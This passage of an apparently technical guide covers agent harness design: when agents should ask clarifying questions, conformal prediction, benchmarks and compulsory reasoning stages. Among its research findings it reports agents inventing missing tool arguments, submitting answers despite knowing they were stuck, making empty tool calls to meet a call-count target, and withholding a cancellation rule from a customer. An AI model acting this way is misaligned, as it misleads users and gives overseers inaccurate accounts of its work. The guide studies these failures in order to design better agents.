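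Dong and colleagues had the language model estimate these probabilities itself and simulate the user's replies. They report that the method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and shopping. When they varied the penalty for asking a question in a guessing task, the method did worse than the best alternative at the two highest penalties. At the highest, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With accurate estimates, the agent should have stopped asking, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help.

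Their cost model also assigns the same cost to every question, which they acknowledge is a simplification. The tenth interruption in an hour probably bothers a real user more than the first and gets a less careful answer.

### Detecting that something is unclear

The simplest check uses the tool's schema, which lists the arguments a call must contain. If a deletion tool requires a location and a number of idle days, the harness can refuse a call that lacks either and prompt the user for the missing argument. However, the model may invent a value to fill a required field, so requiring the field can make the gap harder to see. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, Noisy-ToolBench, in which agents tended to fabricate missing arguments instead of asking for them.

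Builders can reduce this risk by letting each field take the value "not specified" and making the model cite the source of every other value. The harness can then check that the cited words appear in the user's message or in a file. Ordinary code can also count matching targets, so that a request to pay "Harlow" goes back to the user if two suppliers have that name. Neither check will detect a limit that the user didn't state.

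An ask-user tool lets the model decide when to ask the user a question. Claude Code has one, called AskUserQuestion, but Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) write in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that coding agents rarely use such mechanisms at the right time.

The harness can also prompt the agent for a numerical uncertainty score. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that outputs uncertainty scores between 0 and 1 with each action. A builder can set a threshold above which the router asks the user, but Dong and colleagues found that confidence thresholds worked well only after tuning, and that the best setting changed with the task and the burden of asking a question.

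Sampling avoids relying on a single self-reported score. The harness runs the same request through the model several times, groups the proposed actions by their effect and measures how much they disagree. If 13 of 20 samples would delete only local branches and 7 would delete branches on the server, the leading interpretation has 65% support. The harness can use the other 35% as a rough estimate of p in the decision rule.

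*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) tested a version with 20 samples, each using different examples in the prompt. It performed well at some settings but needed 20 times the computation, and in some scenarios none of the samples contained the correct option. Agreement among samples shows only that the model is consistent, so if it always assumes that "branches" means those on the server, all 20 samples will agree and the harness won't ask the user.

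### Conformal prediction

None of these methods tells the builder how often the agent will go wrong. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique for attaching a guarantee to an uncertain model, does so under certain assumptions. Ren and colleagues use it in KnowNo, a system that lets a robot choose between acting and asking. It works as follows:

1. Collect N typical situations and have a person label the correct next step in each. Ren and colleagues used 400.
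2. For each situation, have the model write four possible steps and add a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each.
3. Give the situation a score of 1 minus the probability assigned to the correct option. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
4. Choose a tolerated error rate ε. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call this score s.
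5. In a new situation, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − s.
6. If exactly one option remains, act on it. Otherwise, ask the person to choose.

With 400 situations and ε = 0.15, the position is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341. If the 341st score is 0.90, the harness keeps options with a probability of at least 0.10. For the branch request, the model might assign 0.62 to deleting only local branches, 0.27 to deleting branches on the server too, and less than 0.10 to each of the others. The harness would then ask the user to choose between the first two.

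The remaining options are guaranteed to include the correct one with a probability of at least 1 − ε, here 85%. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls within the first 341 is therefore 341/401, or just over 85%. The guarantee holds even when the model's probabilities are poor, but more options then remain, so the agent asks the user more often.

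The 85% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new situations, so one unlucky set of 400 could give less than 85%. Ren and colleagues tighten the threshold so that the target holds for 99% of possible calibration sets.

The main assumption is that the calibration situations and the new ones are independent draws from the same distribution. This can easily fail when a coding agent moves to a new team, gains a new tool or reads text that an attacker has planted. Changing the model also changes the scores, so the builder has to recalibrate. The method also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the agent can carry out the chosen step.

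Even when all of this holds, the guarantee applies only on average across situations. The agent could be right about nearly every harmless request and still make most of its errors on deletions. A builder who cares about deletions should calibrate on them separately.

An agent's earlier steps affect its later situations, so the independence assumption fails within a run. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences, scoring each by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step. On a physical robot arm that sorted food by preferences it had been told only in part, KnowNo reached 74% task success against a target of 75%, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help in 58% of steps and 92% of trials, which few users of an office agent would tolerate.

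### How often models ask, and when they shouldn't

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much a user's answers help coding agents. They took 500 real software issues and had GPT-4o write a vaguer version of each. Agents worked from the full issue, from the vague one alone, or from the vague one with a simulated user who could answer questions using the full text. Answers improved every model's results, by up to 74% in relative terms, which is roughly equivalent to going from 20% to 35% of issues solved. With answers, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of its performance on the full issues, while Llama 3.1 70B recovered 54%.

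The prompt in that experiment required agents to ask questions, so the 74% shows that answers help, but not that models know when to ask. A second experiment gave each agent either a full or a vague issue and let it choose whether to ask questions. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions on 44% of the vague issues and asked needlessly on 8% of the full ones. A prompt that called questions critical to success reduced these error rates to 18% and 3%.

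The same wording had very different effects on other models. With it, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to ask a needed question 10% of the time, down from 81%, but asked a needless one 36% of the time, up from 0%. Llama 3.1 70B asked questions on 93% of the fully specified issues, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the prompts. Builders therefore need to retest an instruction such as "ask if anything is unclear" on each new model.

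HiL-Bench, which tested newer models in 2026, has gaps that are harder to spot. Trinh and colleagues built 300 tasks, half of them software repairs and half SQL database queries. Each task has three to five gaps, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of "quick", and most become apparent only as the agent works. The agent can ask a simulated person, who answers only questions that target one of the gaps. The table gives the share of tasks solved within three attempts.

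| Model | SQL, all information given | SQL, agent must ask | Software, all information given | Software, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

These figures overstate how often an ordinary task would fail, because Trinh and colleagues excluded tasks that agents could pass without asking, and because an agent has to resolve every gap to succeed. If the gaps are independent, an agent with a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps finds all four only about 14% of the time. Still, all four models could do most of the work when they had the information, so their main weakness was getting it.

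The benchmark measures recall, the share of gaps the agent resolved by asking, and precision, the share of its questions that were relevant. Ask-F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps by asking fifty questions, of which 8% are relevant, would score 14.5%. On the SQL tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex resolved 14.0% of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved 59.2%, but only 35.6% of its questions were relevant.

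An agent that doesn't ask about an unclear request often produces a plausible result that answers the wrong question, and the user may not find out until later. Some models proceed even after recognising a gap. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify the failures and found that in 45% of Claude Opus 4.6's alignment failures, the model acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Builders therefore need to test separately whether a model detects a gap and whether it tells the user.

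Needless questions take up the user's time and can make the result worse. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to write questions for a coding agent. The agent solved 36.8% of issues with the full training, but only 24.4% when they removed the reward for answerable questions. They attribute the drop to unanswerable questions cluttering the agent's context. With no questions at all, the agent solved 22.4%.

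The effect on real people is largely unknown. These experiments used simulated users or assumed cooperative ones, who never get annoyed or click an answer just to dismiss the question. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge in *Ambig-SWE* that their simulated user may be more helpful than a real one.

### Training models to ask

Since prompts are unreliable, several groups have tried to train models to ask clarifying questions. Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Qwen3 32B. Each question that targeted a real gap earned 0.3, each irrelevant or repeated one lost 0.1, and a final reward depended on the share of gaps found. Both precision and recall improved on new tasks. Training on SQL improved the model's questions about software, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something more general than a list of typical database gaps.

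In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues rewarded a model with only 8 billion parameters for asking questions that were new, specific to the issue, answerable and relevant to success. A coding agent assisted by this model solved about as many issues as one assisted by GPT-5 (36.8% against 35.6%), with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. When given the full issue, the agent solved 41.6%.

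Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, report that prompting alone made models either ask about every request or ask questions too vague to help. Their training method, CIGAsk, rewards a question if the user's reply raises the probability that a separate, fixed model assigns to the correct final answer. A second reward depends on whether the request was ambiguous, so the model also learns when to answer without asking.

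All three methods need training data labeled with the missing information or the correct answer. A builder who can't train a model can still use such data to evaluate one. The test set should include clear requests as well as unclear ones, because otherwise an agent that always asks would get a perfect score. *AgentAbstain* does this by pairing each unclear case with one in which the agent should act.

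### When to ask

An answer loses value as the agent does more work that depends on it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper bound:

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t))

Here C(t) is the share of actions up to time t that depend on the missing information, not the cost in the earlier rule. If half the work so far rests on an assumption about the goal, a correction retains at most half of its original value.

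Researchers tested how the timing of clarification affects agents' success on 84 tasks, using the method of *LHAW* (2026), which removes details from tasks that agents can otherwise complete or at least make good progress on. They turned off the agent's ability to ask and supplied the missing detail themselves at a fixed point in the run. On short tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, agents succeeded within three attempts 40% of the time. Supplying the goal 10% of the way through raised this to 78%, close to the 80% they achieved with complete instructions. Supplying it at 30% raised success only to 50%, and supplying it at 70% had no benefit (39%).

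When the missing information was an input, such as which data source to use, success fell more gradually as the answer came later, from 46% to 25%, compared with 33% with no answer. In software repair, supplying a missing goal still helped even 90% of the way through, with 71% success compared with 46% without it. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. The samples are also small, and the figures for unclear goals in the tool-use tasks come from only 18 combinations of task and model.

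When models chose for themselves whether to ask the user for clarification, they asked late or not at all. In 100 sessions each on unclear office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question came about halfway through a session on average.

Many gaps aren't visible at the start, so an agent can't ask about everything up front. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the task description, it found 11% of the gaps in the SQL tasks, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. Exploring first also reduces the number of questions needed. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 read the code before asking and gained about as much information from 4.0 questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from 6.0.

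A sensible order is for the agent to settle the goal almost immediately, then explore with actions that change nothing, and then ask the user about any remaining gaps before the first action that is hard to undo.

### Writing the question

An agent should ask for something the user can observe or decide. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared questions whose answers were in the full software issues with questions whose answers weren't. The answerable questions tended to be requests for concrete evidence, a precise value, a small example or an action the user could perform. A request for the stack trace, the program's record of where it failed, is better than a question about the middleware execution order, because most users don't know such internal details.

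They also found that success levelled off as the number of questions grew, while the share of answerable ones fell. Two or three questions in one message is a reasonable limit for most tasks. The agent should start with the question that most affects the outcome and drop any whose answer wouldn't change what it does. It should send related questions together so that the user has to stop only once, but wait to ask any question that depends on an earlier answer.

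Questions with fixed options work well when the user is choosing between known targets. They are quick to answer, and the harness can interpret the answers without guessing. Dong and colleagues restrict their agent to these questions because it can't calculate the value of a question with unlimited possible answers. The right answer may not be on the list, so KnowNo adds an option for anything not listed. An open question is better when the agent doesn't understand the purpose of the task, since any options it wrote would come from the same misunderstanding.

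For the branch request, the agent could write: "I found 12 old branches on your computer and 14 on the team's server, including 5 that belong to other people. Should I delete only those on your computer, yours in both places, or something else? I won't delete anything until you answer." This gives the user the facts that affect the choice and makes clear what happens in the meantime. After the user replies, the agent should explain how it understood the answer and list the branches it would delete, so that the user can catch a misreading. The deletion may still need approval.

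### When no answer comes

Before the agent asks its first question, the harness needs a rule for what to do if the user doesn't reply. While the agent waits, it can continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the rest of the task is easy to undo, it can choose the most cautious interpretation, state its assumption and carry on. For example, it could write the list of old branches to a file and mark the ones it would delete. If the next step is destructive or affects other people, the harness should save a checkpoint and stop.

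When the waiting time runs out, the harness should return an explicit observation such as "The user has not answered. Do not delete anything." An empty reply is risky because the model might treat it as agreement. The router should also record that the question is still open and block any action that depends on it, or the model may return to its original guess a few steps later.

If the user answers "I don't know," repeating the question won't help. The agent can instead look for someone who does know, such as the branch's owner, or ask the user to choose between a safe default and taking no action.

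## Forcing the model to reason before it acts

An agent can interpret a request correctly and still choose a bad action because it overlooked a rule or misread a result. A forced reasoning stage can catch such mistakes. Designs for this stage differ in who enforces the reasoning and how much of the next action it can still influence.

### Five ways to force reasoning

The simplest way to force reasoning is to require a line of text before each action. In the format that ReAct popularized, this line begins with "Thought", and the harness can reject any reply without one. The method works with any language model, but the harness has to parse the action from the reply, and some models describe a tool call without making it.

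A builder can also add a reasoning field to the tool call. A branch-deletion tool might require a `reason`, a `location` and a list of `branches`, in that order. The reason comes first so that it can influence the list of branches. A model writes one token at a time, each depending on the ones before it, so a reason written after the list could only justify it. The tool's name usually comes before all of these fields, so the reason can improve the other arguments but can't affect the choice of tool.

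A think tool separates the reasoning from the action. It does nothing except record the model's reasoning in its context. The version tested by Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, takes a single piece of text, and its description tells the model that the tool won't obtain new information or change the database. A think tool is normally optional. To make it compulsory, the harness can offer nothing else until the model has used it:

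```
step(state):
    thought  = call_model(state, tools = [think], reply_allowed = no)
    state    = append(state, thought)
    proposal = call_model(state, tools = all_other_tools, reply_allowed = yes)
    return route(proposal, state)
```

The first call has to block ordinary replies, because otherwise the model could write to the user instead of using the tool. The model finishes its thought before choosing an action, so the thought can influence that choice. This approach requires an extra model call at every step.

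Many current models have built-in thinking, which a builder controls with a setting. Some can think again after each tool result to take account of what they have just learned. The provider enforces this reasoning, and the builder's harness has less control over it. Some models adjust how much they think and may write very little before a step that looks easy. A builder who wants to keep the reasoning as a record should check whether the provider returns all of it or only a summary.

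A separate planning stage makes the model work out an approach before it executes anything. During this stage the harness can offer only tools that change nothing. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, use a version in which one model, the orchestrator, analyses the request and then passes tasks to helper agents that search the web, run code or read files. A plan costs less than a thought at every step, but it can go out of date as soon as a tool returns something unexpected. (A user can also review the plan before execution starts, which turns it into something to approve.)

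At best, each of these methods guarantees that the model writes some text before it acts. That text might be "Proceeding as requested", and a minimum length would only make it longer. The model also might not act on its reasoning. It could write that five of the fourteen branches belong to colleagues and then delete all fourteen. Similarly, in the HiL-Bench runs, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck but answered anyway.

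The builder can get a firmer guarantee by requiring the model to state facts that ordinary code can check. If the model fills in a `location` field with `local` but its command would delete branches from the server, the harness can refuse the call. If the model has to name each branch's owner, the harness can compare the names with the repository's records. These checks verify the facts behind the model's argument for deleting the branches, but not the argument itself.

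### When earlier reasoning disappears

The harness designer also has to decide whether to keep old reasoning in the context. Suppose the branch agent reads a planning document at step 12 and concludes that a colleague's project is paused, not abandoned. If the harness then drops the reasoning to save space, the model has to reach that conclusion again at step 30, and it may not, because each call samples a new response. If the harness has also condensed the document, the model may have nothing left to base the conclusion on. The model can also return to an approach it has already rejected, because the reasons for rejecting it are gone.

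An experiment by Żywot and colleagues gives some indirect evidence. Their orchestrator rebuilds its context at each step from a shared store of the initial analysis, earlier steps, tool results and subgoals. When they removed the store, accuracy fell from 55.0% to 36.7% on competition mathematics and from 58.6% to 50.5% on graduate-level science questions, but rose from 14.0% to 18.0% on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Because the store holds more than reasoning, it's unclear how much of the loss came from removing the reasoning.

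Keeping every thought is also risky, because an early mistake stays in the context and can mislead later steps. A reasonable compromise is for the harness to keep a short record of each conclusion and its evidence, such as "feature/export: paused, owner Priya, see roadmap.md". If the model has built-in thinking, the builder should check whether the harness sends earlier reasoning back to the model, since the provider may expect this.

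### What forty thoughts cost

Suppose that a run has 40 steps and the model writes 300 tokens of reasoning at each. That adds 40 × 300 = 12,000 tokens of writing. If the reasoning stays in the context, the model also has to read it again. It rereads the first thought at 39 later steps, the second at 38, and so on down to the last, which it never rereads:

300 × (39 + 38 + … + 1 + 0) = 300 × 780 = 234,000 tokens

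If a model produces r tokens of reasoning at each of n steps and all of it stays in context, it writes r × n tokens in total and rereads r × n(n − 1)/2. At 300 tokens per step, going from 40 steps to 80 would double the writing to 24,000 tokens but roughly quadruple the rereading, to 948,000.

This assumes that the thought and the action come from the same model call. With a required think tool, each step takes two calls, so the model reads each thought once when it chooses the action and twice at every later step. That brings the total to 480,000 tokens. The model also reads the rest of the context twice as often.

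Caching reduces the cost of rereading. The provider stores the results of processing the unchanged beginning of the context and typically charges less to reuse them. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, rereading 234,000 would cost the same as reading 23,400 new ones. Deleting old thoughts from the middle of the context can undo this saving, because the provider has to process everything after the deletion again. Caching doesn't make the model write its reasoning faster. At 50 tokens a second, 12,000 tokens of reasoning add four minutes to the run.

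Having the model reason at fewer steps saves far more tokens. If it writes 300 tokens of reasoning only at steps 10, 20 and 30, that adds up to 900 tokens written and 18,000 reread.

Reasoning can also offset some of the time it adds by preventing unnecessary steps. When Żywot and colleagues turned on thinking in an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator, the average number of turns fell from 3.6 to 2.0, and each query took only 0.6 seconds longer. Thinking in the helper agents added 6.1 seconds, because the orchestrator made about as many requests as before and each one took longer.

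### The think tool in 2025

The think tool became well known in March 2025, when Anthropic published a test of it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The test used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline while following the company's policy. The benchmark's main measure is pass^k, the probability that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. Pass^1 is the ordinary success rate, and higher k measures consistency. For example, an agent that always completes one task and completes another half the time has a pass^1 of 75% and a pass^2 of 62.5%.

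On the airline tasks, pass^1 rose from 0.370 to 0.570 when Claude had both the think tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason about airline requests. On the retail tasks, the tool alone raised it from 0.783 to 0.812. The improvements persisted up to pass^5.

The airline figure reflects the combined effect of the tool and a tailored prompt. Anthropic didn't report testing the prompt alone, so the examples in it may account for much of the gain. Without the prompt, the tool helped less and performed about as well as Claude's built-in extended thinking. Claude could also choose when to use the tool, so the test gives little evidence about a compulsory reasoning stage.

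Anthropic recommended the tool for long chains of calls, detailed policies and decisions where mistakes are costly. It found no improvement when a task needed only one tool call or several parallel ones, or when the instructions were simple. In software repair, it measured an average improvement of 1.6% by comparing 30 runs with the tool to 144 without it.

At the time, Claude did its extended thinking before it began responding, while the think tool let it stop partway through to consider new information. Anthropic later updated the post to note that extended thinking had improved and to recommend it over a separate think tool in most cases, so the 2025 scores are mainly of historical interest.

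### A compulsory think step in customer service

Li and colleagues tested a harness that requires the agent to use the think tool before every step. They ran five models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks and on a set of phone tasks from another benchmark, ToolSandbox. Another model played the user, and each agent attempted every task three times. The table gives pass^1 in percent, first without the think tool and then with it.

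| Model | Retail | Airline | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.1 → 59.7 | 43.3 → 35.3 | 39.3 → 41.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.3 → 65.5 | 44.0 → 52.0 | 46.7 → 45.2 |
| GPT-5 | 74.8 → 69.6 | 50.7 → 42.0 | 24.9 → 28.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.0 → 63.5 | 50.0 → 49.3 | 41.5 → 41.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.8 → 66.7 | 45.3 → 40.7 | 38.1 → 37.1 |

Performance fell in 10 of the 15 pairings of model and scenario. The average change was a loss of about 2 percentage points, with individual results ranging from a loss of 8.7 points to a gain of 8.0. Even for GPT-4.1 alone, the effect varied by scenario, as pass^2 fell from 63.48% to 52.46% in retail but rose from 31.33% to 40.67% in the airline tasks.

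Some of the variation is probably chance. The airline set has only 50 tasks, so GPT-4.1's 8-point gain there amounts to 12 more successes in 150 attempts. The retail losses are less likely to be chance, because that set is more than twice as large and four of the five models did worse on it.

To test whether the models were thinking too little, Li and colleagues compared no thinking with low, medium and high effort, using prompts that asked for a quick intuitive answer or a long step-by-step analysis. More reasoning effort didn't reliably improve success, and in several cases the agent's replies to the user became shorter.

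They also checked whether the simulated user caused the drop. With GPT-5 in that role instead of GPT-4.1, compulsory thinking still reduced GPT-4o's combined retail and airline success rate from 56.2% to 51.3%. Changing the think tool's description helped, but not enough. GPT-4o did better with instructions to consider what the user needed to know, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did better with instructions to plan its next action, but both still performed worse than they had without the tool.

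### The garden hose

One retail task suggests how a reasoning stage can leave a customer worse off. A customer wants to return some items and cancel a garden hose from an order that hasn't shipped. Under the shop's rules, the agent can cancel the whole order but not one item in it.

Without the think tool, GPT-4o told the customer, "I can only cancel the entire pending order, not individual items." The customer kept the order and went ahead with the returns. When the agent was required to think first, it wrote a private note listing the orders and the details it still had to confirm. It then asked the customer to confirm why she was cancelling the hose, without mentioning the rule. She confirmed, unaware that this would cancel the whole order.

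Li and colleagues describe this as a failure of information disclosure. Information disclosure means telling users what they probably don't know but need for their next decision. Disclosure is the reverse of a clarifying question, where the agent lacks information that the user has. They distinguish five kinds, shown here with examples from the branch request.

| Kind of disclosure | What the agent tells the user | In the branch request |
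|---|---|---|
| State correction | That something the user believes is wrong | "Those branches are on the team's server, not your computer." |
| Option | What choices are available | "I can archive them instead of deleting them." |
| Constraint | Which rules limit those choices | "The project's rules keep release branches for two years." |
| Consequence | What a choice will lead to | "Deleting these will remove them for the whole team." |
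| Proactive retrieval | Useful facts the agent looked up without being asked | "Five of the fourteen belong to other people." |

The paper's title suggests that the agent works out the important fact but doesn't share it. The hose case is slightly different because the private note doesn't contain the cancellation rule either. The model had access to the rule but used its reasoning stage to plan a list of questions, so showing the user that note wouldn't have helped.

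### Putting the missing information back

To test whether missing disclosures cause failures, Li and colleagues edited failed conversations and continued them from the edited point. They collected 214 cases in which GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.1 had failed a retail or airline task with compulsory thinking but had completed the same task at least once without it. The procedure had four steps:

1. Find the agent's first change to the database in the failed run, such as a cancellation or refund.
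2. Go back to the last message before it that asked the user for a decision.
3. Compare that message with the corresponding one in the successful run, and rewrite it to add the missing information.
4. Let the same agent and simulated user continue from there.

GPT-4.1 labeled the disclosures and could mark one as present only if it quoted the exact words from the agent's message. For comparison, the researchers also lengthened the original message without adding facts, added material from the failed run's private reasoning, or added material from the reasoning of a new run that had succeeded. The table shows how often each edit corrected the first database change and how often the whole task then succeeded.

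| What the edited message contained | First change corrected | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| More words, no new facts | 6.1% | 19.0% |
| The failed run's own thoughts | 6.5% | 15.4% |
| Missing information from a successful run without thinking | 11.7% | 20.3% |
| Thoughts from a successful run with thinking | 16.4% | 25.6% |

Adding the missing information corrected the first change about twice as often as adding extra words did, which is evidence that disclosure matters. But nearly nine in ten of those first changes still didn't match the successful run, and the difference in completed tasks was too small to mean much. About a fifth of the conversations succeeded after the agent had only become wordier. Missing disclosures therefore explain some of the failures but probably not most of them.

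The failed run's own thoughts helped no more than padding. This fits the hose case, since reasoning that left out the important fact can't supply it later. Thoughts from successful runs worked best, but a builder can't use them in practice because the task must be solved first to get them. The failed conversations most often lacked state corrections and constraints.

As a much simpler remedy, Li and colleagues added a short instruction to the end of the system prompt, the builder's standing instructions. The addition told the agent to interact actively with the user and "disclose as much information as possible" about the database and any potential changes. The table gives combined pass^1 for retail and airline tasks.

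| Arrangement | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No think tool | 57.8% | 64.7% |
| Compulsory thinking | 52.3% | 59.2% |
| Compulsory thinking, told to disclose | 57.6% | 62.6% |
| No think tool, told to disclose | 60.6% | 64.9% |

The instruction recovered almost all of GPT-4o's loss and about 60% of DeepSeek-V3.1's, but both models did best with the instruction and no think tool. Developers of customer service agents should try that setup first, since it adds only a few dozen tokens and no extra model calls. The evidence comes from only two models, both old by now. "As much information as possible" could also overwhelm a real customer with details, so a better instruction would probably name the facts that matter before each kind of decision.

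### Deciding whether to use a tool

Builders sometimes make an agent reason before it acts to prevent needless tool calls. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on tasks ranging from simple sums to calculations no model could do reliably without tools. Without special instructions, the models overused tools. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 tasks that models can mostly solve without tools.

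Asking models to reason about whether they needed a tool helped somewhat on easy tasks. When the prompt told Qwen3-14B to use tools sparingly, its accuracy on these tasks fell by 14.9 points for each one-call reduction in average calls per task. Adding the reasoning step reduced that loss to 6.6 points. On hard tasks, the loss was still 34.7 points with the reasoning step, because the reasoning also led the model to skip calls it needed.

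The reasoning step sharply reduced accuracy for two Llama models, from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama-3.3-70B. The models wrote that they intended to call a tool but never produced a valid call. The experiment only instructed the models to reason first, so an enforced format might have prevented this. A harness should at least count replies that mention a tool without calling it, because they can otherwise be mistaken for finished answers.

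Sun and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity indicated whether a task needed a tool before they wrote anything. A simple classifier trained on that activity scored between 0.89 and 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers used the classifier to start each reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question". This reduced tool calls by 38% with a 1.7% loss of accuracy and required no extra reasoning. However, the method requires access to the model's internals, which most builders who use a commercial service don't have.

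*ToolSearcher* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained models to search through about 16,000 tools and select the ones a request required. Success was measured with F1, which combines the share of needed tools that the model selected with the share of its selections that were right. In one variant, the model had to write a reasoning step before every search, during both training and use. This reduced F1 from 0.513 to 0.462 for one model and from 0.531 to 0.496 for another.

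The second model did select exactly the right set of tools slightly more often with reasoning (33.1% against 31.6%). But Dai and colleagues observed that the thoughts often just paraphrased the request. They had rewarded the model for finding the right tools and not for useful reasoning, so nothing in the training discouraged this.

### Models with built-in thinking

Most of the experiments so far added reasoning through a prompt or a tool. Newer models often reason without either, which raises the question of whether their built-in thinking works better. Dai and colleagues used the same tool-selection task to compare three general-purpose Qwen models with thinking on and off.

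| Model | F1, thinking off | F1, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.443 | 0.392 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.423 | 0.388 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.461 | 0.268 |

All three did worse with thinking, and the newest one's performance dropped the most. Dai and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning may have broadened the searches or drawn them away from the functions the request needed, though they didn't test this explanation separately.

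The results of Żywot and colleagues suggest the opposite. They tested an orchestrator and its helpers, all Qwen3-8B, on four kinds of problem: general assistant tasks (GAIA), competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and questions that require combining facts from several documents (MuSiQue).

| Where thinking is on | GAIA | AIME | GPQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
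| Nowhere | 12.7% | 20.0% | 42.4% | 11.0% |
| Helpers only | 15.8% | 25.0% | 41.9% | 14.0% |
| Orchestrator only | 23.0% | 55.0% | 58.6% | 14.0% |
| Both | 24.8% | 55.0% | 58.6% | 15.0% |

Thinking in the orchestrator produced large gains, and extending it to the helpers added little. Thinking also helped a single agent that called the tools itself, raising its GAIA score from 15.2% to 21.8%. On a fifth benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, every arrangement of the 8B system scored below 5%, which is too low for a useful comparison.

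The kind of task probably explains much of the disagreement. A mathematics problem contains everything the model needs, so more reasoning can produce the answer. The orchestrator stopped using tools for the mathematics tasks once thinking was on. But reasoning can't tell the model what is available in a tool selection task or what the customer will decide in a customer service task, so it has to find out.

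Li and colleagues also tested the think tool on GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b, which already reason before they answer. Each model did worse with the tool in two of the three scenarios. None of these experiments compared a leading commercial model of 2026 with its built-in thinking on and off, so builders who use those models will need to run that comparison on their own tasks.

### Thinking in place of checking

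Individual runs show that reasoning can both prevent and cause mistakes. Żywot and colleagues gave the orchestrator a GAIA task that required finding a character's reply in an online video. Without thinking, the orchestrator called a video analysis tool that didn't exist, received nothing and repeated the call until it reached the limit of 15 turns. With thinking, it recognised that it had no such tool and found the line with a single web search.

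In other tasks, thinking made the orchestrator skip necessary work. It tried to solve a computing problem entirely in its reasoning and gave a confident wrong answer, while the version without thinking ran code and got it right. It also concluded that an online document was inaccessible before trying to open it. Thinking spoiled a search, too, by steering the query towards an answer the model expected. These are selected examples from one small model, so they don't show how common each failure is.

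When an agent can change things, skipping a lookup can do more harm than running an unnecessary one. The branch agent might conclude that nobody needs a project that has been idle for ninety days, when one more command would have shown that its owner edited a related document yesterday. A reasoning stage should therefore make the model separate its observations from its assumptions and check any assumption the action depends on.

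Prompts can also push a model to use its tools more. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, wanted coding agents to reason just enough to choose the next action and then gather evidence. Setting a numerical target, such as "make 50+ tool calls", helped with Claude models. Given the same prompt, Gemini and Grok models often made empty tool calls until they reached the number. A general instruction to use tools as much as possible worked better for them.

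Gupta and colleagues report these as lessons from building their harness and do not report the prompts' effect separately. A target for tool calls also makes little sense for actions that need approval, because the agent could meet it by sending the user more requests. Any such target should apply only to tools that read information, such as searches and test runs.

### Where to put the reasoning stage

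The best case for compulsory reasoning is just before an action that is hard to undo, when the context already contains facts that could change the decision. There are few such actions in most runs, so the cost is small. The stage should ask specific questions, since a general instruction to think carefully invites a paraphrase of the request. Before deleting branches, for example, the harness could require these fields:

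```
user_words:   the part of the request that asks for this action
targets:      each branch, its location and its owner
evidence:     the tool result that shows each owner
assumptions:  anything not yet confirmed
can_undo:     yes or no, and how
```

If `assumptions` isn't empty, the router can send the agent back to look for the answer or to ask the user. The harness can check the targets and owners itself. None of this proves that the user wants the branches gone, so the deletion should still go to the approval gate. (Whether a model reviewer at that gate should see the agent's reasoning is a separate choice.)

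It is also good to require one planning stage at the start of a long task that the agent has to break into parts. The harness should let the agent read before it plans, and prompt for a new plan when a result contradicts the old one. In a system with helper agents, the orchestrator should do this planning, and the helpers usually don't need their own reasoning stage for narrow tasks.

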